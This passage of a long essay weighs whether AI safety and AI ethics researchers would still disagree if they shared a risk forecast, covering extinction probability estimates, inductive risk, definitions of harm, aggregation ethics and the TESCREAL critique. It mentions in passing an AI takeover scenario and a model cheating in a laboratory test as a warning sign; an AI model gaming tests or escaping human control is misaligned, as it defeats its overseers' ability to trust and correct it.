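*More is different for AI* (2022), by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, describes a similar split among people who study the safety of machine learning. People who take what Steinhardt calls the Engineering approach start from past and present systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are minor but likely to get worse. People who take the Philosophy approach think about the most advanced systems imaginable and are happy to use thought experiments, such as Bostrom's AI that makes paperclips at humanity's expense.

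Both approaches can lead researchers to worry about badly chosen objectives, the engineers because of examples like Facebook's recommendation system and the philosophers because of arguments like those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But they often disagree about what an example shows. When a self-driving car fails in unfamiliar conditions, an engineer sees an important weakness, while a philosopher may expect more data to fix it and worry instead about tasks for which humans could never supply the data. According to Steinhardt, committed engineers tend to find the philosophers confused, and committed philosophers tend to think most engineering work is irrelevant or harmful to long-term safety. This is consistent with Field's survey, in which the few safety researchers were slightly less familiar with empirical machine learning than the other experts.

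Steinhardt began closer to the engineers' view but came to think that their own evidence is a reason to look beyond their method. Machine learning systems have repeatedly changed qualitatively as they grew, so we should expect future systems to fail in ways that no present system does. Steinhardt therefore recommends thought experiments as a "third anchor", alongside existing systems and comparisons with humans. But Steinhardt also thinks the philosophers underrate empirical experiments, whose results often apply surprisingly well to later systems.

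The history of surprises is a good reason not to base forecasts on present systems alone. It is a weaker reason to trust thought experiments, because evidence from present systems can be incomplete without thought experiments being any better.

AI ethics also differs from "Engineering." In Steinhardt's example from law, an engineer asks how to regulate self-driving cars, and a philosopher asks whether AI in the courts could undermine liberal democracy. Many ethics researchers would be more interested in the second question. They use plenty of theory, but more of it is about institutions and power than about how an ideal machine would behave.

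### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

Before "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case against probability estimates, one of the safety community's favourite kinds of evidence, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They point out that if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence, because a number alone isn't a reason to believe a forecast.

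A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to similar past events, as a car insurer does with the accidents of similar drivers. There are no similar events for extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from these whether people can build a superintelligent AI or keep control of it.

A forecaster without past cases might still have a reliable theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often a huge one will occur. There is no such theory for the inventions and political decisions that the future of AI depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this leaves only a guess based on the forecaster's judgment. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts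 gave answers between 0.25% and 12%, and participants' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent track record can't show whether to trust someone's forecast of a rare disaster. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always states the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates every rarer danger. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic rule, a standard way to score forecasts, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another standard method.

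These numbers overstate the problem. The imaginary forecasters answer different questions, hardly any of them about rare events, so luck obscures the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, on the order of a thousand would be enough under either rule, which is a lot but not impossible. The bigger difficulty is that somebody who is good at predicting rare floods or bank failures may have no special insight into superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this point, and it is the stronger part of their argument.

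Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do must be able to explain why, and that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The burden of proof is therefore "asymmetric" and falls on those who want restrictions. They do not object to researchers forecasting extinction, or to companies using the forecasts for their own decisions. They also welcome the use of forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects in policy, if the questions are well defined. For example, they agreed with a forecast that gave a 96% chance of machines reaching "parity" with humans before 2040, but thought it meant little because the question defined parity by performance in exams.

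A reader commented on the essay that uncertainty counts against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. It is hard to see how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader reasonably asked whether policies should also help if the risk were high.

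### Whose methods do researchers trust?

Disagreements over evidence are harder to settle when people learn what counts as evidence in separate places. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how the AI safety field forms its beliefs through online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might join a university group, read *Superintelligence*, follow the forums, take a job at an AI company and keep reading safety papers on the same forums. People therefore find friends and careers in the same places where they produce and judge knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community fuses its moral convictions with its claims to knowledge, and that outsiders need to understand this to evaluate the claims.

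This gives outsiders reason to check the field's conclusions, but not to think them false. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately exclude AI ethics, so their study can't show that safety researchers depend on their community more than ethics researchers do on theirs.

Safety researchers have a practical reason for working outside the usual academic system. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center explains that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with overworked reviewers handing the job to ChatGPT. But when researchers mostly read, fund and befriend one another, they lose some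 of the outside scrutiny that would catch their mistakes. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the field.)

Hilton's remark suggests that standards of evidence can depend on forecasts. Someone who expects AGI in two years can't wait for a five-year study, as someone who expects it in fifty years could. Some of the dispute over standards might therefore disappear if the two sides agreed on a timeline, but they would need to agree on some standards to do that.

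Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), traces the quarrel to two theories of knowledge. Johnson associates AI safety with functionalism, which identifies a mental state or ability by what it does, and AI ethics with constructivism, which holds that people build knowledge through their experiences and social circumstances. A functionalist evaluating software meant to detect AI-written student essays might report what share of essays it classifies correctly. A constructivist would ask what that score leaves out, such as the honest students the software flags because English is their second language. The example shows why ethics researchers often distrust a single number, but the theory fits AI safety less well. Many safety researchers fear that an AI could behave perfectly in tests and dangerously afterwards, so they also refuse to judge a system by its score.

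The best recent evidence on what researchers trust comes from *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026), which surveyed 93 experts in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through a conference that attracts both communities. Participants rated on a five-point scale how useful various methods would be for each of four dangers: programmers losing their skills, minority languages disappearing, biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring, and human extinction. Some methods involved studying people, such as measuring how well employees program over several years. Others, such as running an automated test on a model, did not.

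"Sociotechnical" researchers, who include psychologists and people who study fairness empirically, preferred the human methods. For serious dangers that already exist, they rated these methods 0.74 points higher than the alternatives. Technical researchers also preferred them, but by 0.32 points less, or about 0.42. For serious future dangers, the same statistical model implies a preference of about 0.41 points among sociotechnical researchers and 0.09 among technical ones. So the disciplines differed in degree, and whether a danger was present or future made about as much difference as the researcher's discipline.

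Respondents from different disciplines did not differ significantly in how risky they thought the four dangers were. This suggests that people can roughly agree about a risk and still disagree about how to study it. But the survey measured risk on a five-point scale that combined likelihood with severity, which is too coarse to distinguish a forecast of 0.12% from one of 20%.

The interviews give some idea of why researchers distrust each other's methods. One technical researcher complained that colleagues were obsessed with reducing everything to a single score, when nobody had shown that the score measured what it was supposed to. Another suspected that qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher argued that a careful study can learn a great deal from ten people. Money and time also affect which methods researchers use. One interviewee estimated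 that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had abandoned a study of people using AI that would have cost $300,000. Some researchers may run automated tests because they can't afford anything else.

Bo and colleagues, who all do research with human participants, argue that expert panels should recognise the experience of people harmed by AI as evidence. That makes sense for wrongful arrests or unfair hiring, but it is less clear how it would apply to extinction, which would leave no survivors to give such evidence. Their methods involving human participants for that danger were consulting experts who try to make AI misbehave and interviewing teams that had deployed powerful systems. They didn't ask whether participants would trust an expert's probability of extinction, and they grouped participants by discipline rather than into safety and ethics, so the survey offers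 only indirect evidence about the disagreement between the two communities.

### The cost of waiting for proof

Safety researchers have a strong reply to demands for documented harm: waiting for proof is also a decision, and it may be a terrible one when the harm is permanent. Steinhardt warns that some failures could appear too quickly for people to wait for them before acting. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. According to openparliament.ca, Yoshua Bengio told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "nobody has a crystal ball", and that governments should fund research to reduce the uncertainty and also make sure to avoid the catastrophic scenarios.

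Speculative arguments have sometimes been right long before scientists reached a consensus. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and the first international scientific assessment of climate change appeared in 1990. If governments had acted a few decades earlier, on evidence that many scientists still considered weak, the problem would now be easier to solve.

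This reply doesn't justify acting on every frightening story. People can imagine more catastrophes, including an alien invasion, than they can prepare for, so they need some reason to take one more seriously than another. That brings back the question of which arguments to trust. Precautions can also do permanent harm. If a halt to AI delays a cure, some patients will die waiting for it. Governments can also keep emergency powers after the emergency ends.

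This reasoning is also useful to people who don't worry about extinction. Suppose a linguist fears that AI will help drive a small language out of use. By the time a long study has confirmed the decline, the last fluent speakers may be dead. An ethics researcher could reasonably want to act on early signs, while a technology company asked for more data.

People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. The pause letter put it on labs, which it said should have to show their systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Narayanan and Kapoor put it on governments that want to restrict development. Better forecasts alone wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is partly about what companies, citizens and governments owe one another.

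### How much evidence is enough?

Some of the dispute about evidence is factual, such as whether expert forecasts of AI's progress have been accurate and whether a model's test scores predict its usefulness at work. But even people who agree about how reliable the evidence is must decide when they have enough of it, and philosophers of science have long argued that this decision involves values.

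*Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2023) explains that the traditional ideal of value-free science lets social values influence which topics scientists choose but not how they assess a claim. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner objected that scientists can never be completely certain of a hypothesis, so they have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it. That judgment, he argued, should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the possibility of such mistakes *inductive risk*.

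In *Inductive risk and values in science*, Douglas (2000) extended the argument to choices scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. Douglas's main examples come from studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists examining the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed cancer. If they count borderline cases as cancer, they are more likely to raise a false alarm, and if they leave them out, they are more likely to miss a real danger. They can't decide how to trade one mistake against the other on scientific grounds alone, because one may lead to needless regulation and the other to people getting sick.

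This can divide people who agree about the facts. For example, Ruth and Omar sit on a board that must decide whether a company may release an AI model. They have read the same test reports, and both think there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. They also agree that if the board releases a dangerous model, criminals will use it to shut down a region's hospitals for a week, and that if it blocks a harmless one, patients will go without a useful medical tool for a year.

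If blocking a harmless model does 1 unit of harm, releasing a dangerous one does *L* units, and the probability of danger is *p*, then the expected harm is 1 − *p* from blocking and *pL* from releasing. The board should block the model when *pL* is greater than 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *L*). Ruth thinks the attack on the hospitals would be 99 times as bad as the false alarm, while Omar thinks it would be 9 times as bad.

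| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability that the model is dangerous | 5% | 5% |
| Harm of a missed disaster (*L*) | 99 | 9 |
| Blocks the model if the probability is above | 1% | 10% |
| Expected cost of blocking | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Expected cost of releasing | 4.95 | 0.45 |
| Decision | Block | Release |

Omar and Ruth agree about everything the reports show, and their thresholds differ only because they weigh the two mistakes differently. In the meeting, though, they would seem to be arguing about evidence. Omar would say that the case against the model isn't strong enough yet, and Ruth would disagree. Omar would vote to block after a test result slightly more than twice as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a harmless one, since that would raise the probability above 10%. Ruth would vote to release only after a reassuring result more than five times as likely to come from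 a harmless model as from a dangerous one.

In a real dispute, people would probably also disagree about the consequences of each mistake, and that part of the disagreement would be factual. Neither community requires the same strength of evidence for every decision. An ethics researcher might want strong evidence before a government restricts speech to prevent extinction, but much weaker evidence before it stops the police from using facial recognition.

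Setting the standard of proof by how harmful a mistake would be is different from believing whatever is convenient. In the terms of Douglas's *Values in Science*, values have a direct role when someone accepts a claim because they want it to be true, as a shareholder might accept that a company's model is harmless. They have an indirect role when someone asks for more evidence because an error would do serious harm. Kahan and Braman's research is mostly about the direct role, which gives people a reason to doubt their own beliefs, but Ruth and Omar have no such reason.

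The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't need to accept or reject a hypothesis, because they can report its probability and let other people decide what to do. This works well for Ruth and Omar, whose 5% estimate is separate from their thresholds. It works less well if, as Douglas argues, scientists have already had to weigh possible errors while producing the evidence. Someone who estimates the danger of AI has to decide whether a model that cheats in a laboratory test counts as a warning of something worse, much as the pathologists had to decide what to do with a borderline slide. Philosophers still argue about how much this proves, and Dressel questions whether inductive risk rules out value-free science even in principle.

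### What a shared forecast takes for granted

The counterfactual test relies on Jeffrey's division of labour, since it starts from a shared probability. But the test doesn't specify how an ethics researcher would come to put the risk of catastrophe at 20%.

The test is supposed to change the researcher's forecast without changing their values. If independent investigators had documented a series of deadly accidents caused by AI systems, the researcher could accept the forecast without changing their standards of evidence, but the test would then describe a world with much better evidence than ours. If the evidence stayed the same and the researcher came to trust theoretical arguments and expert probabilities, they would have given up a standard that may have rested partly on their values.

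Both versions of the test assume that the two sides assign the forecast the same probability, and therefore that they have stopped disagreeing about the evidence for it. The test can therefore hide a disagreement about how much proof to require and who should provide it. If the two sides then choose the same policy, an observer might wrongly conclude that they had only ever disagreed about a fact.

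Some of the dispute would remain even if both sides agreed on the probability. Ruth and Omar agree on a probability of 5% but vote differently. A person could also privately believe that the risk is 20% and still think, as Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument implies, that a government has no right to restrict people's freedom based on a number it can't justify to them.

One way to reveal the hidden part is to give both sides the same evidence, without telling them what probability to draw from it, and then vary how burdensome the policy is. If an ethics researcher would accept the evidence as grounds for an audit but not for a moratorium, the harm a false alarm would do explains at least some of their caution. If they think the evidence shows nothing, they would reject it even as grounds for the audit. The adversarial collaboration came close to the first half of this, but its main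 questions didn't cover how high a probability would have to be before a government should act.

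## Would they still disagree about what counts as harm, and whose harm comes first?

Ruth and Omar weighed the harm of two mistakes differently, but they agreed about which things were harms. People in AI ethics and AI safety often agree on less. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Gebru had warned about harms to particular groups of people, and Hinton feared that machines would take over. Even if they agreed on how likely each harm was, they might disagree about which was worse or how to compare them.

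### What each side means by harm

Researchers in AI ethics often distinguish between allocative and representational harm, following a 2017 paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues. A system does allocative harm when it denies people something, such as a loan, a job or medical care, and representational harm when it demeans them. The Dutch tax authority did both when it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. Parents had to repay money they were entitled to, and the algorithm rated foreigners as more likely to commit fraud. An auditor can add up the money, but has no obvious way to measure the insult of being suspected because of one's nationality.

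Ethics researchers also study structural injustice, the philosopher Iris Marion Young's term for cases in which many people follow ordinary rules and together keep a group poor or powerless. Suppose several banks use accurate records to predict who will default on a loan. People from one district default more often because discrimination kept their grandparents from buying homes and they have no savings to fall back on. Every bank obeys the law and predicts correctly, but the district stays poor because its residents are refused loans.

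In a lecture in Public Seminar (2026), the philosopher Alice Crary argues that many such injustices are invisible to anyone who doesn't know the history behind them. Crary thinks methods that add up well-being cannot reveal these injustices and may help to hide them. That seems too strong, since an economist can report losses by race or district as well as in total. But the banks illustrate a narrower version of the point, because an audit of their errors would find nothing wrong.

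In AI safety, the central harm is existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Kasirzadeh quotes, covers anything that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" makes applying this definition partly a value judgement. If people lived comfortably on Earth for another million years but never settled other planets, one person could call that a triumph, while another who thinks humanity's purpose is to fill the galaxy could call it an existential catastrophe.

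Two people can give the same probability of existential catastrophe but worry about different futures. The adversarial collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters avoided this problem by defining a collapse in terms of population and economic output.

### Can one account cover both?

Kasirzadeh tries to bring the two kinds of harm together by distinguishing two routes to existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The usual example is Bostrom's paperclip-making AI. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until something triggers a collapse it can't recover from.

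Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has worn away trust in governments, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments can't coordinate a response because few people believe them. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system is powerful enough to cause all this, but each problem makes the others harder to contain.

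On this account, the risk of catastrophe doesn't depend entirely on superintelligence. An ethics researcher who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could still put the risk of existential catastrophe at 20%, and a safety researcher would have a reason to worry about disinformation and surveillance. Kasirzadeh recommends that governments combine central control of the most advanced AI, as with nuclear weapons, with a network of regulators who watch for problems building up in different parts of society.

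The weak point is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic showed how fast a disruption can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that a society would never recover.

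The account also leaves open how much each harm matters in itself. Kasirzadeh counts a harm as existential only if it makes a collapse more likely, and acknowledges that not all social risks do. The Dutch scandal ruined families without noticeably weakening civilisation. Anyone who cared about the harm to the parents only because it might contribute to a global collapse would have almost no reason to help them. People can accept Kasirzadeh's account of how present harms could lead to a catastrophe and still disagree about what a government owes the parents.

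### If catastrophe is near, who are its victims?

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) gives unexpected support to Häggström's point that a superintelligence only years away would kill people alive today. Torres separates the process of going extinct, in which people suffer and die, from the state of being extinct, in which nobody is left. On "further-loss" views, both are bad, because extinction would also prevent future happiness, art or scientific discovery. On "equivalence" views, extinction is only as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves.

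Torres, one of AI safety's harshest critics, holds an equivalence view with some qualifications. Torres thinks there are very strong reasons to prevent a violent extinction, since it would kill more than eight billion people. Torres reports that even most of the philosophers who think it would be better if humanity no longer existed reject killing people to bring that about. Torres doubts that AI will cause our extinction, but that is a disagreement with the safety community about facts. If Torres accepted the community's forecast, Torres's own values would favour preventing the catastrophe.

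The numbers are large even on a sceptical forecast. With 8 billion people alive, a 20% chance of extinction means 0.2 × 8 billion, or 1.6 billion, expected deaths. At 0.12%, the sceptics' median in the adversarial collaboration, the figure is 0.0012 × 8 billion, or 9.6 million. That is about as many people as die of cancer each year. (The sceptics' forecast also covered a collapse with some survivors, so 9.6 million is a little high.)

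Nobody thinks cancer is too rare to bother with, so a person who accepts the 0.12% forecast and still sets the risk aside needs a further reason. That reason might be factual. A programme that removed 1% of the risk would save 96,000 expected lives if the risk is 0.12%, and 16 million if it is 20%, but perhaps no such programme exists. The reason might also be psychological. Torres notes that people feel the difference between three murders and four far more than the difference between two enormous death tolls, and suggests writing a large number as a long sum of smaller ones to make it sink in. If the reason is neither factual nor psychological, it must be moral.

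Concern for future generations still makes a difference in some cases. Suppose a shelter would let 10,000 people survive a catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone, and the same money could save 5,000 people from malaria. If the catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening, the shelter saves 2,000 expected lives, so someone with an equivalence view should choose the malaria programme. But the survivors could have descendants. Torres cites longtermist estimates of at least 10^58 possible future people, most of them digital, and anyone who gives any weight to even a tiny fraction of them will choose the shelter.

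They would also choose it at 0.12%, or at one in a billion, so their view hardly depends on the forecast. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalls hearing this argument more than ten years earlier, when someone said that even a tiny chance of a murderous superintelligence made preventing it the most important thing to work on, because so many people would live in the future. Gebru thought this was ridiculous.

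Unlike the shelter, though, most AI safety policies would protect everyone alive now as well as their descendants, so people can support them without deciding what they owe to future generations.

### Helping the worst off first

Bristow and colleagues describe the values of AI ethics as prioritarian or egalitarian. A prioritarian gives extra weight to helping people who are badly off. That does not necessarily mean dealing with present harms first, because human extinction would kill badly off people too.

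Suppose a government can either save *n* people in extreme poverty from death or fund a programme that removes 1% of the risk of extinction. Torres cites an estimate that 712 million people live in extreme poverty. If the government counts each of their lives *w* times as much as anyone else's, and the probability of extinction is *p*, then saving the *n* people is worth *nw* and the safety programme is worth

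0.01 × *p* × (7.288 billion + 0.712 billion × *w*).

The table shows how high the risk of extinction must be before the safety programme is worth more.

| Weight on a life in extreme poverty | If the alternative saves 1,000 people | If the alternative saves 100,000 people |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.00125% | 0.125% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.013% | 1.3% |
| As high as you like | 0.014% | 1.4% |

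At a shared forecast of 20%, the safety programme wins in every case. At 0.12%, it wins if the alternative would save 1,000 people and loses if it would save 100,000. Beyond a certain point, raising the weight makes almost no difference, because it applies equally to the 712 million poor people whom an extinction would kill. (The weight mattered more in the budget example because it applied only to present harm.)

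In these examples, giving priority to the worst off never favours the alternative when the risk of extinction is above 1.4%. A prioritarian could still reject the safety programme by denying that it would remove anything like 1% of the risk, but that would be a disagreement with the safety researcher about a fact. If the programme removed only 0.01%, every threshold in the table would be a hundred times higher, and the prioritarian would prefer the alternative in the last row, which saves 100,000 people, even if extinction were certain.

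### Duties and debts

Some people believe that certain acts are wrong however much good they do. Gebru describes on Truthdig the Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's outputs. One of them said that five months of the work had damaged his mental state so badly that he lost his family. If the companies wronged these workers, people who hold this view would say that no reduction in the risk of extinction could excuse it, however likely extinction is.

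More moderate versions allow exceptions when enough is at stake. Suppose it is permissible to wrong one person only if doing so saves at least a million lives. A programme that removes 1% of the risk saves a million lives in expectation when the risk is 1.25%, so the exception would apply at a risk of 20% but not at 0.12%. Someone who finds a small chance of saving everybody less compelling than saving a million people for certain would require a higher risk before making an exception.

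However, a duty not to wrong people limits how a government or company may reduce a risk, but doesn't justify ignoring it. A lab can treat its data workers decently and also study alignment. The same duty may also support the safety community's demands. A company that builds a machine with a 20% chance of killing everyone is endangering eight billion people without their consent. Even if the chance were 0.12%, or about 1 in 830, few people would agree to let a company expose them to it. An ethics researcher who cares about consent therefore has a reason to oppose such a project that doesn't depend on adding up expected deaths.

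A duty to repair an injustice is different because it requires somebody to spend money. The Dutch state owes compensation to the parents it falsely accused, and it doesn't owe them any less because other people are in danger. But a debtor can sometimes put off a payment during an emergency, as long as the debt remains. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely the disaster is and how long the emergency lasts. If there were a 20% chance of extinction within two years, and the money would do a lot to prevent it, the state could reasonably ask the parents to wait. But if the 20% were spread over the rest of the century, many of them would die before they were paid.

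Roytburg and Miller use "deferred justice" for the worry that equity will have to wait until somebody has dealt with speculative future risks. The worry is reasonable, because no one is likely to announce that the risk from AI has fallen to zero. With that risk at 0.12%, it is hard to see any case for making the parents wait.

### Refusing to add people up

A deeper objection is to adding up harms and benefits across different people at all. Crary cites John Rawls's complaint that utilitarians don't "take seriously the distinction between persons". Someone can sensibly accept a painful operation for the sake of their later health. But if a society makes one person suffer so that others can benefit, the person who suffers gets nothing in return.

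Torres illustrates the problem on Truthdig with a thought experiment from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky asks whether it is worse for one person to endure fifty years of torture or for an unimaginably large number of people to feel the slight discomfort of an eyelash in the eye. If small discomforts add up, enough eyelashes are worse than the torture, and one should choose the torture. Many people conclude that they shouldn't add up harms in this way.

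Human extinction would kill everyone, rather than do a little harm to many people. Even someone who compares people's complaints one at a time, instead of adding them up, would find eight billion people with about as strong a complaint as anyone can have. To set the risk aside, this person also needs a view about how to treat harms that may never happen.

The best-developed views of this kind come from contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. Steuwer describes how contractualists disagree over "ex ante" and "ex post" views of risk. On an ex ante view, a person's complaint gets weaker as the harm to them becomes less likely. An ex post view is based on the complaints people would have once the outcome was known.

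On the ex ante view, preventing extinction may not come first even if the forecast risk is very high. Suppose extinction has a probability of 20% and a programme removes one hundredth of that risk. Each person's chance of being killed falls by 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500. The programme is therefore worth one five-hundredth of a life to each person, so anyone who would otherwise suffer a certain loss greater than that has a stronger claim to the money.

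In general, if the certain loss is a fraction *h* as bad as death, the view favours the safety programme only when 0.01 × *p* is greater than *h*, or when *p* is greater than 100*h*. For a loss one-thousandth as bad as death, the risk of extinction must be above 10%. For a loss one-hundredth as bad, the view never favours the programme, even if extinction is certain. If someone who dies loses forty years of life, a hundredth of that is about five months, so five months in prison because of a false facial-recognition match might be a loss of about this size.

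On this view, a government facing a 20% risk would spare one person five months in prison rather than prevent 16 million expected deaths, which many people will find as hard to accept as the torture. The result depends on how much of the risk the programme removes. A treaty that eliminated the whole 20% risk would give each person a claim worth a fifth of a life, which easily outweighs the five months. So someone with this view might refuse to fund a small research grant but support an effective ban on superintelligence.

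Philosophers have mostly used these ideas against longtermism. Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* argues that plausible doubts about adding up people's claims conflict with longtermism on both the ex ante and the ex post view. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* makes a similar argument from contractualism. Heikkinen's *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* (2022) disputes the claim that longtermism is compatible with a wide range of moral theories. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* considers what contractualism implies for charitable priorities. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets.

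The arguments against longtermism are less effective against someone who expects a catastrophe soon. A person who might live ten thousand years from now may never exist, and has only a tiny chance of benefiting from anything we do today. Someone alive today with a 20% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe this decade has a much stronger claim on us. A critic can therefore reject longtermism and still have to take that person's claim seriously.

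### What if AGI were safe?

The moral views so far concern how to respond to a danger. Gebru and Torres also object to what they think the builders of AGI are trying to achieve. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. On Truthdig, Torres calls transhumanism, the idea of using technology to radically enhance humans, the backbone of the bundle. Longtermism combines the bundle's main themes into a vision of the future in which people become digital, live forever and settle space.

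DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people pursuing AGI, who build systems that harm marginalised groups while using the language of safety to evade accountability. Torres thinks that optimists and pessimists about AGI want much the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone before they reach it. If so, those two groups disagree mainly about a prediction, while Gebru and Torres object to the future that both groups want.

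Even if engineers proved that AGI would never escape human control, Gebru and Torres would still oppose a posthuman future that a small group had chosen for everybody else. They also object that this vision makes present suffering look minor. Bostrom once described the worst disasters of the past as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres accepts that longtermists would still call such disasters bad, but thinks comparing them with an astronomically large future encourages people to trivialise them.

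Even the word "human" can hide this disagreement. Torres points out that the longtermist philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use it to include any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological". On that definition, digital beings could replace our whole species without causing human extinction. Two people could both want to prevent "human extinction" while one hoped for this replacement and the other found it repugnant. Their dispute isn't merely verbal, because if they were forbidden to use the word "human", as in Chalmers's method, they would still disagree about whether *Homo sapiens* should give way to digital successors.

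*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, by Brennan, questions whether the TESCREAL label tells us anything about the people it describes. Bristow and colleagues report the objections that the label lumps together distinct ideas and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its supporters believe. Vilaça (2026) objects that Torres's account of transhumanism in the extinction article rests on just two texts by Bostrom. Even if transhumanism did grow out of eugenics, that wouldn't show that every transhumanist hope is wrong, or that AI is under control.

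But the objection to replacing humanity doesn't depend on any of this history, and some people in AI safety share it. Torres borrows the term "digital eugenics" from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who gave a 2024 talk called "Why we should build tool AI, not AGI". Gebru and Torres end their paper with similar advice, urging researchers to work on well-defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols rather than try to build a system that knows everything.

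### Justice needs survivors

Safety researchers can reply to anyone who puts justice first that extinction would end every claim to it, since the dead can't be compensated or treated equally. Torres describes a related argument that extinction would be bad partly because it would cut off humanity's "unfinished business", such as achieving world peace and the rule of law. Someone who cares about these projects has a reason to prevent extinction even if they don't care about trillions of digital people.

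In an edited quotation in HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023), Torres accepts that if AGI kills everyone, "marginalized groups lose along with everyone else". But Torres adds that they also lose if the money goes to preventing hypothetical disasters, because society will go on ignoring these groups.

The safety reply is a good answer to someone who thinks that only present injustice matters, but it doesn't show how much to spend on survival. A hospital has to prevent fires to treat anyone, but it shouldn't spend its whole budget on sprinklers. The reply is also a weak reason for victims to wait. Suppose the Dutch state delayed the parents' compensation to pay for a programme that removed 1% of a 20% risk of extinction. Their chance of escaping extinction would rise from 80% to 80.2%, while they went without money that could help them now. They would have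 a much better reason to accept the delay if it paid for something that removed nearly all of the risk.

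## Would they still disagree about AI companies and power?

A government wronged the Dutch parents, but critics in AI ethics more often accuse companies. They see the companies' warnings of catastrophe as part of the wrongdoing. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, complained in June 2023 that people were using the "ghost story" of existential risk to divert attention from the problems regulation needs to solve. That autumn, Joy Buolamwini said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts money and legislators' attention.

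Timnit Gebru has given the fullest recent version of the argument. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, reports that President Trump and the heads of leading AI firms signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House on 29 September 2026. Two days later, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that technology executives market their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She said they were lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws, and called this regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules to suit themselves.

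In November, Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that the message she hears behind the warnings is that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She linked this rhetoric to the planned stock listings of OpenAI and Anthropic and to the defence contracts they want.

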